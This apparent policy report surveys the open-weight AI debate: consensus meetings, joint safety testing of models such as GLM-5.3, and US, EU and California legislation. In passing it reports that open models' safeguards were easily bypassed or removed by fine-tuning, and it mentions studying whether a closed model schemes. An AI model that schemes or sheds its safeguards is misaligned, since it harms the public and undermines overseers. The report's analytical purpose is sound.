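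By early 2023 Leahy was running Conjecture, an alignment company, and EleutherAI had turned from producing models to studying them. Its leaders wrote in *The View from 30,000 Feet* that they were now free to do the research they had wanted the models for, and they named Leahy to the new board. That March he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he has since campaigned against the race to superintelligence.

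Much of this is consistent, since a person can want weak models published for study and still want nobody to build much stronger ones, open or closed. But Leahy used to say that the trend would continue whatever EleutherAI did, and a campaign for a halt makes sense only if governments can stop it. He seems to have changed his mind more about whether the trend can be stopped than about the value of studying open models.

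### Whether older models or supervised access would do

A safety advocate can fully accept the research case for open models and still oppose publishing the strongest ones. Researchers could work on older open models, or study new ones under supervision, without anyone else getting the new models' weights.

Much of this research already uses older and smaller models. Miller and colleagues found that 49 of the 100 most-cited papers mentioning GPT-2 needed its weights, although some of those papers date from when GPT-2 was new. Most of the models in their sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one or a few advanced chips. Few university groups could have run GLM-5.3 at full size, so a longer delay would have hindered them little at first.

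Millidge considered this objection and doubted that GPT-2 would be enough. He would have liked the whole field to pause at about the level of GPT-3, which he thought was harmless but similar enough to stronger AI that researchers could learn a great deal from it. Because the laboratories did not pause, researchers limited to old models would be studying systems less and less like the ones that worry them. As some evidence for this, Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the difference between what a model can do with and without its safeguards grows with the model's size, so a team that measured this difference only on small models would underestimate it for large ones.

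*Position* proposes a compromise that would require each frontier laboratory to publish a small "analog" of its main model. It cites the LLaMA family as evidence, since researchers first developed several safety tools on LLaMA that later worked on closed frontier models, and Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue. Meta's revenue is weak support for a rule that would bind every laboratory, because Meta earns its money from advertising, while Anthropic earns its money from selling access to models. The safety tools are better evidence, though they also suggest that researchers can do a lot without the full-size model.

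Supervised access would let researchers study different questions. They can't learn whether OpenAI's unreleased research model schemes by examining GLM-5.2, so those who study that kind of danger need access to models inside the laboratories, whatever happens to open weights. Companies could in theory let outsiders fine-tune closed models freely and read their activations. Miller and colleagues explain that companies mostly don't because deeper access exposes valuable intellectual property.

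Researchers usually reply that supervised access makes for worse science, because a company can change or withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open weights wherever they can, and tells reviewers to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing these problems. It makes an exception where the closed model is itself the subject of the study. An access scheme could partly answer the objection by keeping a frozen copy of each model for, say, ten years.

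The problem of who gets in would be harder to fix. If 804 of the 954 safety papers came from people with no link to the established safety organisations, a scheme that favoured known names would shut out most of the field. A student with an odd idea would have to persuade a company to let her test it, perhaps on the company's own product.

Alignment research is a strong reason to keep publishing capable models, but a weak reason to publish the most capable one immediately. A three-month delay sets researchers back by three months, whereas a permanent stop would set them back further every year, because frontier models would develop behaviour that the last open model never showed.

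### Joint tests and shared tools

Open-model developers have worked with public institutes and safety groups in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the testers became involved before or after the weights were public.

| Project | What each side supplied | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Meta had published the weights; American, British and Singaporean institutes led the tests | None, since the model was already public |
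| *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford trained and attacked new models | None, since they made the models for the experiment |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, 2026 | Z.ai had published the weights; CAISI supplied public and private tests | None, since the model was already public |
| Staged release of GLM-5.3, 2026 | Z.ai gave early access; security firms evaluated the model | Weights came two weeks after launch |
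| Open-weight framework, 2026 | Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote it together | None on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had already released |

The 2024 pilot test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made up answers to questions about a text it had been given. None of these is a catastrophic risk, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how testers in different countries could examine the same model and compare results. An open model suited that purpose because each institute could run an identical copy that Meta could not alter during the test. In the same months, the American and British institutes tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement with the companies. Those tests took place before release, so unlike the pilot, they could have influenced a launch.

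AISI's most widely useful contribution is probably Inspect, its software for running evaluations. AISI published it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for presenting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. The same test can then run on a closed model through its API or on downloaded weights. This lets companies, governments and their critics run the same test and debate the results instead of the method. The most sensitive tasks, such as those about pathogens, still have to stay private.

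MLCommons, a maker of safety benchmarks whose AI Safety Working Group included developers of both open and closed models, told the NTIA in 2024 that industry-wide safety benchmarks depend on people being able to publish weights. One likely reason is that a benchmark needs a fixed point of comparison, and a downloaded model does not change.

*Deep Ignorance* went further than testing. Its authors included Biderman and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, so an organization that publishes models and a government body concerned about their risks shared responsibility for the result. They also published both the filtered and unfiltered models they had trained, so other researchers can attack the method. Publishing them was a reasonable risk at 6.9 billion parameters, but the decision would be harder for frontier models.

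CAISI and AISI have tested Chinese open models without a partner by downloading the weights and running them on their own computers, which is an advantage for a government that does not trust the developer. Non-profits can do the same. The Next Web reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the harmful hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given. Defenders and buyers can learn from these assessments what to expect, but the results arrive too late to affect the model's release.

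No public agreement from 2026 seems to let an institute examine an open developer's model before the weights are released. MacCarthy reports that Washington's voluntary reviews exclude open-weight models, which suggests that American developers have little reason to seek such an agreement.

### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

Z.ai came closest to a real test before release, though it used private security firms. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and let vetted partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service before releasing the weights. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason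 for delaying a release.

The restriction was designed to be temporary. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have set no end date for requiring organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

The evaluation delayed the release but probably could not have stopped it, because Z.ai set the release date before the testers had reported. Z.ai said at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). It used some of that time to strengthen the model's safety controls, but these proved easy to bypass.

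TechNode also reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes the improvement to further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so a group with enough skill, data and computing power could have tried to add similar abilities without waiting for Z.ai. Very few groups could have done this, so the delay still kept GLM-5.3 from ordinary criminals for two weeks. But evaluators who want to know what a release makes possible should look at what further training could add, as well as what the model can do at release. Millidge had worried about something similar, a lagging open model that improves quickly because so many people are working on it. In this case Z.ai made the improvements itself, in about two months.

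### What Concordia AI brought

Concordia AI published a Chinese-language report on responsible open-sourcing in April 2024, some time before it wrote a framework with Z.ai. In 2026 it co-hosted workshops on the subject in Paris and Shanghai, the second with the safety organisation FAR.AI. Five Concordia AI staff and three from Z.ai wrote the framework. Stephen Casper, lead author of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, gave feedback on it. Safety researchers in Britain and America therefore had some influence on a document that a leading Chinese developer has put its name to, which few government channels have achieved.

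The partnership is a limited check on Z.ai. Tse and colleagues don't say which side contributed what, but Concordia AI is a co-author, and an auditor would need more independence from Z.ai. Wagner, who praised the GLM-5.3 delay in August, also gave feedback on the framework, which presents that delay as an example to follow. The advice may still be good, but someone else should judge whether Z.ai follows it.

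A public institute could do that cheaply. Closed developers hesitate to give outsiders their weights because a leak would destroy the model's value. A company that plans to publish its weights in two weeks loses very little by giving them to testers now. The deepest kind of testing, in which evaluators fine-tune the model as an attacker would, is therefore easiest to arrange with the developers who most need it. A Chinese company might not want to send an unreleased model to CAISI, and Beijing might not allow it, but an institute in Singapore or Shanghai could run the same tests. The developer would also have to agree in advance which test results would lead it to withhold the weights.

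## Organised dialogues and surveys

Since 2024, several organisations have invited openness advocates, safety advocates and people with views in between to identify and write down what they agree on. The resulting documents are useful evidence, but the organisers choose who attends, and participants who have to sign a single text can leave out points they cannot settle.

### Carnegie's seven points

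The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy institute in Washington, held one of these meetings in late April 2024 at a conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. After several days of structured discussion, the participants co-signed a paper. Its 18 authors included staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, as well as Elizabeth Seger and Helen Toner. Four worked for Carnegie. None of the 18 came from a Chinese developer, or from a group such as MIRI or PauseAI that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. They spoke for themselves and made no commitments for their employers.

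Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, wrote that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to describe a fight between rigid pro-open and anti-open camps. They set out their common ground in seven points, most of which look sound more than two years later:

| Agreed in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models both have a place, but a few, mainly future ones, may need a more restrictive release | Microsoft's July letter and Amodei's reply both opposed a ban |
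| Openness is a range of options, and publishing weights is only one of them | The Linux Foundation grades models on a scale, while the Open Source Initiative sets a single standard |
| Publishing weights tends to magnify both a model's benefits and its harms | The July signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights |
| Developers should weigh added risks against added benefits, and test stronger models more | Analysts still disagree about which baseline to compare with |
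| There was no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have | Researchers report misuse of open models, but cannot say how much harm the openness added |
| Release decisions are value judgements, so those who make them must explain their reasons | Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 omits the standard the model had to meet |
| Open models are not the same thing as open-source software | People still often call open-weight models "open source" |

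The first point contains the hardest problem. Bateman and colleagues agreed that a model with particularly harmful abilities might need "precautionary friction", meaning a staged release or structured access. They thought a small number of existing models might already need it, but did not name one or specify which abilities would justify it. They called drawing such lines in specific cases the major policy debate, and left it open. A Meta employee and an Anthropic employee could therefore both sign the paper and still disagree about how to release the next model.

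They also listed seventeen open questions, including how much difference publishing weights makes, given that closed developers' monitoring was immature and unevenly applied. Nobody could tell how often the theoretical safety advantages of a closed model appeared in practice. Those advantages did not appear in the case of the July 2026 attack, which OpenAI discovered late.

Participants also disagreed about whether better tests could settle large policy decisions, so even people who accepted every measurement could still be divided on this question. Some hoped that tests would show how close a model was to a danger zone. Others expected people to keep arguing about where the zone was and to fall back on simpler rules such as the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against a possible great harm before all the evidence is in. Bateman and colleagues added that people who benefit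 from delay might exploit the limits of tests, as had happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases.

The remaining questions include some unusual proposals, such as designing models that destroy themselves in certain situations. Another is to require companies to buy large amounts of insurance, so that insurers would act as informal regulators. Companies might also join with civil society groups to create independent foundations that set standards for release. Two questions concern whether companies' risk thresholds are working and what form they should take. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models, a gap their framework is meant to fill.

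### Whether the conflict receded

In its summary of the paper, Carnegie said that ideological conflict between the camps was "receding". But Carnegie published the paper on 23 July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, and by the summer of 2026 Washington was debating a ban on open models. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, published about two years after the Bellagio meeting, describes the choice between open and closed AI as "a live policy debate" that is no longer a fringe question. Mozilla considers it unsettled what meaningful openness requires, where the guardrails should be, and who should have a say in setting them.

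The claim still holds up as a description of specialists' views, but not as a forecast of the politics. In July 2026, companies that disagreed in public repeated much of what Bateman and colleagues had agreed on. But the dispute over who should decide had grown, and it involved far more money and far more governments than in 2024. Bateman and colleagues had partly expected this. They wrote that experts still dominated the discussion, and that it might bring "polarization, populism, and gridlock" once more interest groups joined.

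Calling the hostile debate no longer "productive" was also partly a way of asking people to stop having it. Experts who accept an invitation to look for common ground are more likely than most to want this, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people who would have refused to sign think.

### The Columbia Convening

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics organised a different series of meetings. The first, in 2024, brought together more than 40 people to work out what "open" means for AI models. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) published the proceedings as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. The second, on safety, took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, the day before an international network of government AI safety institutes met. The French government co-sponsored this second meeting to prepare for the AI summit it was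 to host in February 2025.

Twelve participants spent six weeks beforehand writing a 40-page background paper, and a professional facilitator helped the full group of more than 45 people find agreement on the day. The group worked on five topics: definitions of harm, safety tools for open models, filters for harmful content, the risks of agents, and ways for the public to take part.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of the second meeting, defines safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does. On this definition, a model's safety depends on where people use it and whom it affects, so no model is safe in the abstract. The paper compares AI to cars. A safety standard can protect only the driver, or also children in the back seat, or also pedestrians, and a larger car that appeals to buyers may be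 more dangerous to everyone else on the road.

Much of their research agenda is practical. Developers who use closed models through an API usually get some built-in filters, while those who use open models often have to find their own. They struggle to compare the available filters, many of which work best in Western languages. Participants also discussed agents that choose a babysitter or book a holiday. Each step may look harmless while the combination leaks private information or wastes money, so a filter that checks one output at a time may miss the problem. Participants proposed deciding in advance when a person must step in.

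The agenda excludes the case that worries safety advocates most. François and colleagues concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They set aside attacks by skilled and motivated adversaries, and hidden flaws planted in a model's training data. They also set aside everything a developer can do during the original training except filtering images of child sexual abuse out of datasets, because most of the concerns they covered came from people who build products with models that others have trained. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments later showed that filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that has withstood extensive fine-tuning.

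The list of participants helps explain the scope. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, the organisers' account of the day, lists people from Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the US AI Safety Institute, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI or any Chinese developer. David Krueger, a Montreal academic who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, was a rare exception in a group that mostly worried about other harms. Several participants thought AI safety discussions neglected existing harms, such as those from AI used in warfare.

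The agenda is therefore good evidence that people who favour openness have a serious programme for making AI safer, but weak evidence that the two camps can agree, because few people from the safety camp were there to object. Some people also took part in more than one meeting, and any agreement among the three documents is partly due to some of the same people having written them. Deborah Raji of Mozilla and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI took part in both Bellagio and San Francisco, and Sayash Kapoor took part in both Columbia meetings before he helped to write the joint article described next.

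### Opponents who wrote an article together

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, had publicly argued with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, called the main disagreement "paradigmatic" and listed three one-to-one debates between members of the two sides. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, about why middle ground was hard to find.

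In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop attended by Kapoor, Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* side, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an article, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

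This is better evidence of agreement than the Bellagio paper because the authors were clearly not picked for their moderation, and the workshop was organised to find disagreement rather than consensus.

The agreement depends on a distinction between AI before and after "strong AGI", defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. Before that point, all five co-authors expect AI to spread gradually through the economy and remain mostly a tool. They also agree that it would be far from normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years, but they disagree about whether it will. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

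The article never mentions open weights, but three of its points bear on them:

- *Transparency.* Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during training and afterwards, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Both camps have asked for much of this.
- *Wide use.* The authors think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders learn to use it against cyberattacks and other threats. An openness advocate could quote this point with approval.
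- *Caution about alignment.* People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. A company can follow this rule in its own service, but it cannot make strangers follow it with a downloaded model.

Agreement about the next few years also resolves less of the dispute over open models than over closed ones, because governments could tighten the rules on a closed model if strong AGI were close but could not recall an open model once it was published. The *AI 2027* team might therefore agree with Kapoor and Narayanan on every near-term prediction and still be more reluctant to publish a capable model.

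The five authors also agreed to keep working on measurements that would show early which of the two futures is happening. This may be the most useful outcome of any of the meetings for the dispute over open weights, because the results could change what one side thinks is safe to release.

### Workshops and panels in 2026

Concordia AI gathered ideas for its framework with Z.ai at two workshops in 2026. The Paris workshop was part of the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The Shanghai workshop took place in July at the World AI Conference, where the Chinese government was promoting open models. China also launched an international organisation there to promote more open AI governance, and Moonshot unveiled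 Kimi K3, according to He's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*

The framework gives Concordia AI and Z.ai's conclusions but doesn't show how far the participants agreed, and its acknowledgements mention them only as a group. Agreement is easier to judge for the Bellagio paper, because readers can look up who signed it and what they had said before.

Public panels are even easier to check, though panelists don't have to agree on a shared text. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) draws on ten public discussions of open source at that summit to identify the views most likely to shape policy. This approach can include speakers whom a small private meeting would leave out, but the writer then decides what counts as a shared view.

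### What polls can and cannot show

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents do not have to reach agreement, but the results depend on whom pollsters ask and how. François and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the investment firm a16z, in which 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies reported a strong preference for open-source models. They give neither the sample size nor the exact question, and a16z invests in AI companies. Even a well-designed version of this survey would measure what businesses want to buy rather than which policies their leaders support. An executive might prefer an open model for customer service and still want the government to stop the release of one that could help make a virus.

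Wording would matter just as much in a poll of the public. People asked "Should anyone be able to download the most powerful AI?" might think of criminals, while people asked "Should a few companies control the most powerful AI?" might think of monopolies. Many people would probably answer no to both. In his informal polls, Vitalik Buterin asked respondents to choose between a monopoly and a delay, but didn't offer the option of publishing the technology. A more informative poll would describe a particular model, state what testers had found, and ask the same people about several ways of releasing it.

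### Counting disagreement in research papers

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety with AI ethics by studying papers instead of people. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as discrimination and decisions that nobody can appeal. The divide between safety and openness advocates is different, although some ethics researchers, including Raji, also advocate openness.

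Their collection contains 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the fields. The ethics papers come from two conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and from 1 to 4 on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. These scores placed the papers in four groups:

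| Relation to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Little or no engagement | 95.4% |
| Both fields' concerns side by side, without much debate between them | 72 |
| Direct engagement that builds something shared | 59 |
| Direct engagement that rejects the other side's framing | 32 |

Open hostility and conversation are thus both rare in the research literature. This helps explain how Bateman and colleagues could see a calm debate among specialists while a loud one continued elsewhere. The study leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument takes place, and it covers papers only up to July 2025, a year before the dispute over Kimi K3.

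The exact counts are less certain than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores, and at first their own scores agreed only moderately with the model's. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disputed and changed their own when persuaded, so the higher agreement they report is not a fully independent check. They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had placed in the largest group. If, hypothetically, 3% of that group were engaged papers, they would have missed about 100 in addition to the 163 they found, though most papers would still ignore the other field.

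A second model then sorted the arguments in the 163 papers into 15 themes. Only the openness and security theme appeared significantly more often in some of the three smaller groups than in others. Many papers that combined the fields' ideas discussed openness in terms of misuse and staged release. Some of the papers that built something shared also discussed who controls AI and who can afford it. One argued that open weights protect people against a company changing its strategy, and another warned that access can be "colonial" if it costs too much.

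Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the main disagreement is about how much centralised control is justified, and that technical answers are still missing. They recommend research that addresses misuse and power together. Removable knowledge modules would suit such research, because someone would have to decide whether a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi could get the complete model on the same terms as one in Boston.

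## Laws and bills that both camps have backed

Supporting a bill commits an organisation more than co-signing a general statement, because a bill specifies who must do what and what happens if they don't. A provision counts as shared here only if a named body from each camp has supported it in writing. Three of the seven likely candidates meet this test. Anthropic often has to stand in for the safety camp, and companies that publish model weights often have to stand in for the openness camp, so commercial interests affect the evidence on both sides.

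| Provision | Safety side | Openness side | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing power | Anthropic | Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | California's scheme depends on state funding; a federal bill has reached committee |
| Published safety policies | Anthropic, Encode | Meta, Mistral, Z.ai (as voluntary promises) | Law in California; federal bill pending |
| Lighter duties for less capable models | Anthropic | Hugging Face, EleutherAI | Law in California and the EU |
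| EU open-source exemption, except for systemic risk | Future of Life Institute (for binding the strongest models) | Hugging Face, EleutherAI (for the exemption) | Law |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Three members of the *AI 2027* team | Kapoor and Narayanan | Proposed |
| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic, Encode | Kapoor and Narayanan | Law in California; federal bills pending |
| Funding for AI security institutes | Anthropic | Hugging Face and Meta joined the US institute's consortium | Draft bill |

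### The three that pass

Public computing power has the best evidence of support from both camps. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation began to pilot in January 2024, gives researchers computing time, data and models. Anthropic, Ai2, EleutherAI and Hugging Face contributed to the pilot, which shows more commitment than signing a statement of support. The CREATE AI Act would make the resource permanent, and the House science committee met to amend it on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). California's version, CalCompute, is part of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, but work on it can't start until the legislature funds it.

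Published safety policies narrowly qualify as something both camps have backed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish how they would manage severe risks from their models. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and the youth-led safety group Encode co-sponsored, requires such policies from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. However, a company can promise to publish a policy without supporting a law that requires one. Mistral went further in 2025 by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

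Both camps have also asked for lighter requirements on less capable models. Amodei would exempt the models of startups and universities from mandatory testing. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others asked EU lawmakers to make requirements proportional to a model's risk. Most laws set the threshold by computing power. SB 53 and the main federal proposal start at 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model fall below both thresholds.

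Computing power is easy to measure, but it becomes a poor guide to danger as training gets more efficient. The federal proposal would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If a developer learned to build an excellent hacking model with a fifth of the threshold computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

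Each camp campaigned for one half of this compromise. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub argued for protecting open-source developers, while the Future of Life Institute urged governments to impose binding rules on the most powerful models. This is weaker support than endorsing the whole compromise, but neither camp could call the resulting law a defeat.

Who benefits from such an exemption depends on how it defines open source. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict who may use a model, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which has extra terms for larger businesses, would probably not qualify. In the United States, the proposed *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would make developers disclose information about their training data but exempt open-source models. Under the Open Source Initiative's strict definition, the exemption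 would excuse only developers who already disclose that information. Under the looser everyday meaning, it would also excuse Z.ai, whose model card for GLM-5.3 doesn't describe the data, and openness advocates would have won an exemption from disclosure they have been demanding.

### Testers, whistleblowers and institutes

Testers who attack a closed model may break its terms of service, lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In March 2024 a group of researchers, including Kapoor, Narayanan and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, asked companies to commit not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research if they report flaws responsibly. That October the US government declined to exempt AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms. Kapoor and Narayanan later joined three members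 of the *AI 2027* team in calling for the law to protect outside researchers, but all five wrote as individuals.

This protection would most help people who study closed models. People who test downloaded weights have no account that a company could suspend, and many open licences already permit alterations. Testers may still need protection in biology, where a report on how to restore a model's dangerous knowledge could itself be dangerous. A good law would therefore protect testers who report such findings privately, without guaranteeing them the right to publish everything.

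Whistleblower protection has similar backing, from organisations in the safety camp and individual academics in the open-source camp. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks. Two federal bills with provisions on AI whistleblowers had not reached a committee vote by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Anthropic asked Congress in 2023 to spend more on the government's standards agency, which now houses CAISI. Hugging Face and Meta joined the American institute's consortium in 2024, but that did not amount to asking for more funding for the institute. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Under the same draft,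 lead developers of open-source code could get funding to find and fix flaws, with controlled access to selected frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Giving defenders structured access in this way fits both camps' arguments about cyber security.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, divided the camps because it would have made developers responsible for models that other people had changed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If someone downloaded such a model and spent $50,000 fine-tuning it, the law would have treated the result as a version of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its use in an attack. Responsibility would have passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only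 if they spent more than $10 million on it.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode sponsored the bill. After amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent the bill's author a joint letter of objections, and Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI mainly sells closed models, so not all of the opposition came from openness advocates.

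SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, kept the published safety plans but dropped the shutdown duty and the liability for catastrophic harm. Large developers must follow their own published policies, all frontier developers must report serious incidents, and the state can impose fines of up to $1 million per violation. The computing threshold for frontier developers counts the original training plus any further training by the same developer, according to the definitions on Counsel Stack. Fine-tuning by someone else therefore does not add to the original developer's total, and a hobbyist who alters a frontier model does not become a frontier developer. The law makes nobody specifically responsible for a dangerous alteration, which removed the openness camp's main objection.

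### What an open developer could comply with

Four other duties still divide the camps. An open-weight developer can meet most of them before it publishes and few of them afterwards.

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a test | Can comply | Can retest its own copy, but cannot correct other people's |
| Obey a government block | Can comply | Can close its own service and download page only |
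| Pay for harm from altered models | Can reduce the risk by testing, filtering or withholding | Cannot prevent alterations |
| Be able to shut the model down | Can comply | Can shut down its own service only |

**Testing before release.** Before publishing a model, an open developer could give testers the weights, let them fine-tune it as an attacker would, and wait for the results. This would delay release, and a test written for closed models might check only the published version. Testing every altered version would be impossible because users post thousands of them, so a workable rule has to apply to the original developer or to very large modifications. Anthropic has supported a Massachusetts bill that requires independent testing every six months, with public reports, while OpenAI backed a version without that requirement, Axios reported in July. Once a model has been downloaded, later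 tests could warn its users but not protect them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal proposal in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require a licence, but it lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for a year would therefore have to assess it again before releasing its weights, and publish a report on its abilities and risks. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it, so a company could release it in stages, as Z.ai did.

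The bill also includes something like the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook under this exclusion, but not a rival's open model. This is stricter than comparing each release with the last one, and it guards against small increases in risk adding up to a large one.

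Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. A government can reverse the release of a closed model, but it can do little about published weights except block their release beforehand.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could suspend a model for at most 135 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could also go to court. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier, which would have to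 report an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

An open developer can fully obey an order only if it arrives before publication. Four and a half months is about as long as the measured lag in hacking ability, so an order at that stage would give defenders some useful time. Even a day after publication, the developer can do little more than take down its own page. The orders apply to the developer, so they might not reach American cloud companies that host somebody else's model, which are the companies MacCarthy wanted to use for enforcement. Openness advocates have reason to like the clause that makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds. It would rule out an improvised ban justified by imminent catastrophe, but not one based on trade or intellectual property.

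**Liability for altered models.** No developer can guarantee that strangers won't misuse a copy of its model, so a liability rule can amount to a ban, depending on what it requires. If developers must pay for any catastrophe involving any copy, only companies that could afford the loss or thought it unlikely would publish capable models. If developers must take reasonable care, they can comply by testing a maliciously fine-tuned version, filtering the training data and withholding models that fail the test. SB 1047's final version was closer to a reasonable-care rule, but courts would have had to decide what care was reasonable, and small developers who build on large companies' models feared that those companies would stop publishing them. A safe harbour for developers whose models passed a specified adversarial test might reassure small developers, but how well it protected the public would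 depend on the test.

**Shutting a model down.** The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off users' access and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, lists ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters, but no open-source advocacy group.

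The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more lenient towards open weights than its name suggests. It covers companies that offer a model through an API, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism" and earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. The model must also have used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A developer that only publishes weights and earns nothing from them would not be covered. A developer that also sold a popular hosted version could switch that version off, but might be expected to switch off downloaded copies too. A cloud company that earned enough by hosting the same model could become responsible for the model on its own servers, which is sensible because it controls them.

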